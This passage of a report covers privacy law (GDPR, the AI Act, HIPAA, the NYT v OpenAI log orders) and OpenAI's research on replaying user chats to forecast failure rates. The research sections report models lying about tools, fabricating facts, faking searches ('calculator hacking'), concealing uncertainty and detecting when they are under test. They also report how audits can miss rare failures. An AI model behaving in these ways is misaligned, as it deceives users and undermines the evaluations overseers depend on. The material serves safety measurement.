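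OpenAI's API terms rule out training by default but have no separate rule for evaluation. For customers under the GDPR, a processor can't treat the lack of a rule as permission. But a company's role depends on the operation, and the EDPB wants companies to work it out case by case. A developer may be a processor when it answers a prompt and a controller when it sends the bill.

The hospital could instead instruct the developer to grade a sample of the hospital's traffic and return the counts, which the hospital could then choose to share. The developer would remain a processor throughout. It would need this instruction even if it kept only anonymous totals, because running an anonymisation algorithm is itself processing and needs its own legal basis, as The Privacy Partnership Podcast notes in an episode on the EDPB's anonymisation draft.

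### When a chat stops being personal data

None of these rules apply to anonymous data. Developers often describe their samples as "de-identified", which is not a category in the GDPR. The regulation distinguishes pseudonymised data, which somebody can link to a person again using additional information kept separately, from anonymous data, which nobody can link to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used.

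The leading case on the boundary is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, put Banco Popular Español into resolution, an alternative to ordinary insolvency. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the SRB then had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments, replaced names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share data with Deloitte.

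Jones Day (2025) draws three points from the ruling. Personal opinions necessarily relate to the person who holds them. Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for a recipient who can't reverse the codes. The duty to inform people applies when their data is collected, so the SRB should have named Deloitte as a recipient even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation's definitions are identical to the GDPR's.

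A developer that strips account details from its chats is in the same position as the SRB, because the chats remain personal data in its hands as long as it can reconnect them to accounts. Deleting the key linking chats to accounts may not be enough, because if the original chat is still in the user's history, the developer can find it by searching for a distinctive sentence. Moving the sample to a separate safety team doesn't obviously help either, since both teams belong to the same company. An outside evaluator without the key is closer to Deloitte's position. But Deloitte received comments on a bank's collapse, whereas chats can contain a CV, a home address or the name of the user's manager, so the text may identify people even without a key.

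In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines to apply the ruling. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, once final, they will replace the regulators' 2014 opinion, and that the same dataset can now be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. Under the draft, a company can either assess what each relevant party could realistically do with the data or use a simpler, stricter approach that may treat some data as personal unnecessarily (EDPB, 2026). The draft's three criteria all bear on chat logs. No Record Isolation means nobody can single out one person's record, No Linkage means nobody can match it with other data about the same person, and No Inference means nobody can deduce something specific and new about an individual.

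Totals can also fail the third criterion. Freshfields notes that the EDPB applies it to aggregate data, for example where someone can work out an outlier's attributes from group statistics. Nobody could learn anything about a particular user from a worldwide count of 200,000 crisis conversations, but they might from a count of one crisis conversation in Maltese from a named company on a given day.

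| What the developer holds | Status for the developer | Status for an outsider without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with account details | Personal | Personal |
| De-identified chat, text intact | Personal while the developer can link it back | Often personal, because the text can identify people |
| Features of one chat, such as language, length and topic | Personal while the developer can link them back | Depends on how rare the combination is |
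| Category counts over many users | Usually anonymous | Usually anonymous |
| Counts of one or a few users | May be personal | May be personal |
| Overall failure rate | Anonymous | Anonymous |

Item weighting, which uses features of individual records, therefore remains subject to the GDPR even after the developer deletes the text. Category reweighting usually falls outside the GDPR if the developer produced the category counts lawfully.

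Search logs raised a similar problem in 2026, when the European Commission was working out how Google must share queries and clicks with rival search engines. Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, reminded the Commission that the GDPR still fully applies to other people's data in the records after the searcher is anonymised. A chat about a user's ex-husband raises the same problem. In *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, Rijo (2026) reports a dispute over whether contracts can compensate when technical measures leave data identifiable. The EDPB called the click data highly unique but accepted an anonymisation scheme backed by contracts, which a lawyer considered inconsistent with the Board's own guidance. Talus warned that the measures might not be enough in other settings, so a chatbot developer can't safely copy them.

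### The GDPR changes still under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The part amending the AI Act is already law, but the part that would amend the GDPR is not. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, talks between the institutions can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

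The member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data but added a clause on pseudonymisation. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes the September draft, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual. The clause would largely write the SRB ruling into law, and it would help outside evaluators more than developers that hold the re-identification key.

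Another proposed clause could matter more for replay. The Commission's Article 88c covers legitimate interests as a ground for developing and operating AI systems, and a Council of the EU discussion paper pairs it with a new exception for sensitive data. Testing a model before release is plausibly part of developing it. In *AI*, the campaign group noyb argues that the member states' version, now numbered 88bis, would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. It also argues that the clause's references to the right to object and to companies' general duty to put the GDPR's rules into practice add nothing to current law. If noyb is right about the effect, the balancing test for the 10,000 chats would become a formality. Even then, the developer would still need the hospital's permission to use its logs, because a new legal basis would not turn a processor into a controller.

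### Monitoring duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some companies to keep records and monitor how their systems perform. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime.

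None of this applies yet. National Law Review reports that the AI part of the omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Data Protection Report (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products.

When the duties begin, they may give model developers little usable data. The provider of a recruitment tool is usually the company that built it, not the developer of the underlying model, so that company or its customers will hold the logs. The Act also requires records of events, which need not include the full prompts needed for replay. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus extends the legal basis for certain processing to detect bias, which widens one route to sensitive data. But the extension doesn't obviously cover measuring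 how often a model helps with violence.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks (those that could cause serious harm across the EU), and track and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties published in July 2025, adds monitoring after release. Its suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering channels for incident reports and using privacy-preserving logging.

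A developer would be taking a risk if it cited these duties as its legal basis for replay. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, but Article 55 doesn't mention sampling conversations, a voluntary code is not an obligation, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. The Code also concentrates on systemic risks such as weapons development and loss of control, so it gives less support for counting insults or bad medical advice. A developer could more safely use the duties as evidence that its interest is legitimate, then go through the other steps as before.

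### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a developer there can usually run the 10,000-chat test if its privacy notice allows it and no state law or contract prohibits it.

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors. It does not normally cover symptoms that someone describes to a consumer chatbot. A developer that handles records for a hospital is a contractor, or "business associate", and may de-identify them for its own use only if its agreement with the hospital permits that. Records count as de-identified under HIPAA if the holder removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and knows of no way that the rest could identify someone, or if an expert finds the risk of identification very small. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the purpose of the procedure as "legal rather than technical".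 A chat stripped of those 18 kinds of identifier could still count as personal data in Europe.

California gives processors more freedom than the EU does. Its privacy regulations let a service provider use a client's data internally to build or improve the service it supplies to that client, even if the contract doesn't mention that use. A failure-rate test on that client's traffic might qualify.

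The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes action against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning for rewriting its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had already collected. In February 2024 FTC staff warned that AI companies could be acting unfairly or deceptively if they quietly changed their terms to allow new uses of customers' data. The warning is not binding, and it focused on training and sharing. But a developer that told users it would look at their chats only to investigate abuse would take a risk if it changed its terms so that it could also use chats it already holds to test new models.

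### The court orders for ChatGPT logs

Litigation can force a developer to keep logs it would otherwise delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles. In that case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output that it would normally have erased, including chats that users had deleted. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved.

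During those months, the only obstacle to using deleted chats was legal. OpenAI still had the text, but only because of the lawsuit, so using it to test models would have been the plainest case of the purpose problem. European users' chats raise a further problem because the GDPR's "legal obligation" basis covers only obligations under EU or member state law. An American court order doesn't qualify by itself, so a company needs another basis even to obey it.

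The publishers also wanted to read the logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the dispute concerned 20 million conversations drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those from Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had not explained how handing over anonymised logs would endanger users' privacy when a protective order restricted how the logs could be used. She refused to reconsider, and OpenAI (2025) filed formal objections on 10 December.

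OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected that proposal and that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. Wang had reasoned that chats without any copied text could also be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Calculating a failure rate similarly requires the chats without failures, because the rate depends on the total number of chats.

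A sample like this would be very useful to safety researchers. If a new model were run on all 20 million conversations, a failure that happens once in 10 million, too rare for ordinary tests to find, would appear about twice on average. The publishers can't use the sample this way because they received the chats for a copyright case. It also contains no business traffic, and its newest prompts are now two years old.

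In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 9 July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes their allegations that it deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide some or all of the copyright claims without a trial.

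## Evidence from replaying the logs of users who allow it

OpenAI has run a test similar to the imagined one with 10,000 chats, but on a far larger scale. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations through new models, forecast how often each model would fail after release, and later compared the forecasts with what happened. They used only chats from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's terms leave it unclear whether that setting governs safety testing, but here the company acted as though it did.

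The method grew out of *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, which Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll published on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. The larger study reused that post's list of misaligned behaviours with small refinements. In March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI piloted the method on users' conversations with GPT-5.2. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still called the pipeline experimental and credited the earlier research only with predicting whether a failure rate would rise very sharply. OpenAI announced the full study in June.

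### From a logged chat to a forecast

Deployment simulation has five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in a setting that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
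4. The researchers add anything new to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind of failure and count. The share of responses that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on live traffic and compare the results.

Each replay covers a single response, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new model. For example, someone who gets a warmer answer might confide more in the next message. The researchers simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

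They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, self-harm and encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as claiming to work on a task in the background. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader, and for the second group it could also read the new model's private reasoning.

### Whose chats counted

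The main analysis used about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, all "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer.

| Model in the conversation | Dates | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
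| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the researchers used the text. They left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, employees' chats and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out conversations with attached files, because the pipeline could not process them and not because of consent. This removes the chats in which someone uploads a medical letter or an employment contract.

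### Forecasting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. The researchers pooled the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the simulation with the challenging prompts that OpenAI already used for release decisions. Both methods cover nine kinds of disallowed content, and the live rates for these changed by at least 1.5× in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of failure, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of at least that size.

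The simulation's lead over the challenging prompts comes partly from three extremism cases, where those prompts could not indicate a direction of change. Without those cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the challenging prompts seven times out of ten. In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less than 1.5×, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

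Only four of the 13 large moves belong to GPT-5.4, the one launch whose outcomes the researchers had not seen when they finalized their forecasts. The simulation got all four right, a good result on a tiny sample, while the challenging prompts got two.

### Forecasting the rate

The rate itself is harder to predict. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across the launches, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. Across 60 pairs of failure and launch, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

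A high correlation is easy to achieve here. GPT-5.4's failure rates ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 responses, so any method that identifies the common failures will score well. In the study's figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the log-scale correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts. The rates are failures per 100,000 responses, and an error of 2× means the prediction was twice or half the true rate.

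| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of reusing the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
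| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |

The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current pipeline.

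For nine of the 20 failures, the forecast was off by more than 1.5×, and it was too low each time. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous for a developer who wants to show that a failure is rare. An ordinary upper bound would not have given enough protection. If the replay used about 200,000 responses, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 is based on about three failures, and the 95% upper bound is about 4 per 100,000. The true rate was about nine times higher. The bound accounts for chance in sampling, but not for differences between the replay and the live product.

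### The contest with last time's rates

The researchers wrote down three hypotheses in advance. Two were that the simulation would beat the rates from the previous model and that it would beat rates derived from the challenging prompts. To compare forecasts they used a log score. If a forecast says that a share p of responses will fail, and K of N responses do, the score per response is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

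A lower score is better, because it means that the forecast gave a higher probability to what happened.

The simulation did not outperform the old rates. It scored better on 11 of the 20 failures but slightly worse on average, and the p-value of 0.66 gives no support to the hypothesis. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rates are hard to improve on.

The researchers point out that the simulation was more accurate than reusing the old rate for eight of the 11 failures whose rates moved by at least 1.5×. This comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in all 11 cases. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will move. For the nine steadier failures, the simulation was more accurate three times.

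The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's live failure rate better than the challenging prompts did for six of nine kinds of failure. The challenging prompts give a failure rate on hard cases, so the researchers had to convert it into a rate for real traffic. For each kind of failure, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates for the three earlier models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's live rate. The conversion did especially badly on non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 had passed every challenging prompt. It predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, while the simulation predicted 12.0 and the live rate was 11.4.

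### Which results were blind

The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. The April forecasts were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. A programming error had made the challenging-prompt predictions worse. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a poor forecast.

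| Version of the analysis | p-value against old rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March forecasts, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, the difference in score for each failure would be equally likely to favour either one. Nine failures allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns of signs, and in the corrected analysis 24 of them favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the observed one, giving a p-value of 24/512 = 0.047. The researchers say that this result should not count as confirmation, since they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones complete before release, were not significantly better than either rival at the 5% level.

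The simulation would have scored better on average than the old rates if fabricated facts had been excluded. The log score depends on absolute differences, so a 2.5× error on this common failure affected the score more than the 21× error on calculator hacking.

Removing personal details from chats may distort measurements of this failure. OpenAI suspected in April that its de-identification software was causing false positives for fabricated facts, and that the effect might differ between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This could happen if the software deletes a real name or date and the grader then mistakes the model's answer about it for an invention. If so, de-identification protects users but makes the measurement less accurate, even in chats that the developer has permission to use.

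### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the live model works. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Let F be the forecast, made by running GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations. Let S be the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and L its rate in live use. Then

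F/L = (F/S) × (S/L).

F and S come from the same model in the same replay environment, so F/S measures the effect of the change in conversations. S and L come from the same model and the same period of traffic, so S/L measures the effect of the replay environment. The two ratios can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×, according to Williams and colleagues. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers mainly blame a sampling pipeline that differed from the live product's, and they have since fixed it. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search repeated weeks later may return different pages.

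In July, OpenAI reported progress in its safety report for GPT-5.6. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned conduct. These figures measure S/L, so they exclude any change in what people ask. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the pipeline too much since making them.

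For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared two simulations so that errors common to both would cancel. It ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same kind of replayed traffic and forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. Such a comparison can support a claim that one model will be worse than another even when the estimated rates are biased, but it works less well if the replay distorts the two models' behavior differently.

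The age of the logs also matters. For the typical failure, the live rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated its models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' behaviour are not the only possible explanation. The researchers had sampled from long periods for coverage, but concluded that the most recent traffic might have served them better. If so, a developer allowed to keep text for only 30 days loses less forecasting accuracy than one might expect.

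### How rare a new failure the audit can find

The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4's live traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a threshold rate, θ. Unknown failures are harder to find than known ones are to count, because nobody can write a grader for them in advance. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of failure that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that at most 10 new kinds existed. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any kind with a rate of θ or higher.

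The chance of missing at least one of ten kinds is at most the sum of the ten separate chances. Allowing 0.5% for each therefore keeps the total within 5%. The sample had about 700,000 responses, so θ is the rate at which a failure has a 0.5% chance of appearing nine times or fewer:

P(Binomial(700,000, θ) ≤ 9) = 0.005.

For a rare event in a large sample, the count closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of occurrences. That number has to be about 20 before the chance of seeing nine or fewer drops to 0.5%. Hence

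θ ≈ 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%,

or about one response in 35,000. The simple 3/n rule would give 0.0004% for a sample of this size. The audit's threshold is almost seven times higher because one occurrence is not enough for it to recognise a new failure, and because it has to cover ten kinds at once.

The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. The strength of this result depends on the assumption that the audit catches every failure with 10 or more examples. To support that assumption, the researchers cite a later test in which they ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's launch and it detected calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. They call this limited evidence, and calculator hacking was fairly common. A subtler failure could occur 50 times without the audit detecting it.

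The 700,000 responses also date from after the launch. Before a launch the developer has only replays, and with 200,000 of them the same requirements would give a threshold of 0.01%, or one response in 10,000. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 responses would contain no example 37% of the time.

A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The researchers suggest that future versions could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong, then use weights to correct for the oversampling. This would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability of the model if none of the old conversations use that ability.

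### Replaying coding agents on staff traffic

The study excluded customers' coding agents, but the researchers ran a separate test using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own employees, for which they had a full copy of the code. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict, so a second model simulated the tools' replies. It could consult the original session, the code, a database of past replies and read-only versions of network services. When the second model had these resources, a judge shown a real and a simulated session picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the figure was 11.6%.

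Later models may be better at spotting a replay. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, about the same as the 5.4% for live ones. In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test in 9.6% of sessions. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but those came from a mix of models, so the two rates are not directly comparable. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about its internal use of the model, because its employees' work differs from customers'. Staff logs are therefore a weak substitute for the business traffic that contracts make unavailable.

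### Why a good forecast says little about excluded chats

In the main study, the researchers made their forecasts from ChatGPT conversations that had passed the filters, then scored the forecasts on live conversations that had passed the same filters. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the method works for those users and that kind of use. Williams and colleagues accept this and describe their rates as most representative of the filtered conversations.

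Suppose, for example, that users who produce 10% of the visible traffic account for half of its harassment failures, and that all of them switch off model improvement. The visible failure rate falls by 44%, although the model is the same. The next forecast is lower and the check after release matches it, but ChatGPT's users as a whole meet as much harassment as before. The researchers list privacy updates among the possible reasons the sampled conversations might differ from later traffic. A company could cause such a shift by changing whether model improvement is on by default.

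The study gives some idea of how much the choice of conversations can matter. Moving from GPT-5.2's traffic to GPT-5.4's changed the rate of some failures by up to about 2.5×, even though both sets came from consumers who had passed the same filters a few months apart. The excluded traffic differs in more ways. For example, API requests often carry another company's instructions, and Enterprise chats are mostly about work. The main study doesn't measure the resulting error, which could be larger or smaller than 2.5×. Its closest test used WildChat, a set of publicly shared chats from 2023 and 2024, which gave less accurate but still informative forecasts of the visible ChatGPT rates.

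The check after release can also miss errors that affect the forecast and the outcome equally. The same graders produced both, so a failure they never detect would be missing from both.

The live rate for self-harm failures was 3.7 per 100,000 responses. That rate applies to ChatGPT users who chose a Thinking model, attached no files and left model improvement switched on. A hospital that uses GPT-5.4 through the API under zero data retention can use the figure for its own patients only by assuming that they ask similar questions in similar circumstances. The replayed logs can't be used to test that assumption because they contain no hospital traffic.

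## Evidence from publicly shared conversations, and who declines to share

An outside auditor can't sample OpenAI's logs, but anyone can download WildChat, the public dataset Williams and colleagues used to make their less accurate forecasts. The auditor can have a model write new responses to WildChat's conversations and count the failures. The count is useful only if people who shared their chats use AI in much the same way as people who didn't.

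### How researchers collected WildChat

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI demonstrations. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement about the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm in a second window that the team could publish it. The dataset contains about 1.04 million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses, collected from April 2023 to May 2024. Before release, software removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details.

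People could use the chatbots for free only if they agreed to make their transcripts public, so the service had no users who refused. The selection happened earlier, when people decided whether to accept those terms.

WildChat's offer attracted an unusual group of users. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages, compared with 0.16% in ShareGPT, another public collection. In WildChat, 89% of the flagged messages were flagged for sexual content. People agreed to share the chats in both datasets, but ShareGPT's contributors shared existing chats, while WildChat's users agreed before they typed anything. A few users can also produce much of the data. One prompt designed to make the model write explicit stories appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from 211 users.

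Zhao and colleagues expect WildChat to overrepresent IT workers and members of the Reddit communities where links to its chatbots circulated. They also think anonymity attracted toxic requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that the service lacked ChatGPT's usual rate limits and may have drawn people with low incomes or in countries where ChatGPT is banned. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, warns that the service could encourage sensitive or forbidden tasks. OpenAI's researchers had the opposite worry, that people who share voluntarily would leave out sensitive subjects. Both could be right if WildChat has many chats with explicit fiction but few about users' own medical results.

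*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger, later release of WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The table gives the share of conversations on four subjects among people who used each service on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
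| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users had the same interests as Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat's later release also contains many prompts built from identical templates, apparently sent by software, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024. The products may explain some of the difference, because Copilot's users mostly looked up facts. But a test that draws its prompts from WildChat has a different mix of prompts from at least one large consumer service.

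### How well WildChat predicted ChatGPT's failure rates

That difference matters only to the extent that it changes the failure rate, which OpenAI could check against its own logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final response to each. They graded the responses for 19 kinds of failure and compared the rates with those in ChatGPT's live traffic, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

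About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the live rate, a factor of about 11. An estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 responses could therefore mean a live rate anywhere from about 0.9 to 110. The correlation between estimates and live rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for the main study's forecasts from recent logs. The failure rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so even a rough method should separate the common failures from the rare ones.

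Ranking models on a single kind of failure is a harder test. Across 18 kinds, the rankings from WildChat and live traffic had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the main study, which used three models, rankings based on WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. WildChat prompts also triggered GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the live rate, even though users wrote them at least 18 months before that model's release.

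The main study gives smaller errors than the blog post. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 1.75× with recent ChatGPT logs and 2.44× with WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the models they added, o3 and GPT-5. The lists of failures also differ slightly. For example, the post includes help with biological weapons and omits sexual content involving minors. If the added models explain the post's larger errors, WildChat did worse on those two older models even though they are closer in time to its chats, so the age of the chats is probably not its only weakness.

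When the graders looked for dishonest or evasive conduct, they read the model's private reasoning, which outside auditors usually can't see. The table shows the average error for those failures with and without that reasoning.

| Publication | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader sees only actions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, three models | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| Sheahan and Carroll, five models | 3.6× | 4.0× |

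The loss is modest on average, and in the three-model study it could be due to chance (p = 0.115). But it is severe for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. A grader that reads only a confident answer has trouble telling whether the model had doubts.

Predictions from WildChat were much worse for six failures that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. These failures are misrepresenting completed work, promising background tasks, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll report errors "about 37× larger" for these six than for the rest. That can't be a ratio of average errors, because the six are among the eight kinds of misconduct whose average error was only 3.6×. Predictions for the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical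 score, so there is better evidence that they were worse than there is for how much worse. The likely cause is that WildChat contains little agentic work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

These results allow a rough upper bound on the rate of an ordinary chat failure in an OpenAI model. If an auditor replays 100,000 WildChat conversations and finds no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.003% for WildChat's mix of prompts. Multiplying by 11 to allow for the spread of errors gives about 0.03% for ChatGPT. This bound is weaker, but an outsider can calculate it without OpenAI's permission. The factor of 11 covered 95% of the estimates across all kinds of failure, but errors were much larger for agentic failures, so it may be too small for those.

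Nobody has shown that the same factor holds for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This supports a ranking, although an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The other companies' live failure rates weren't available for comparison, so the result can't be used to estimate them.

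### How refusals distort a failure rate

OpenAI's WildChat test, like the main study, used live rates from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, so it provides little evidence about people who refuse to share.

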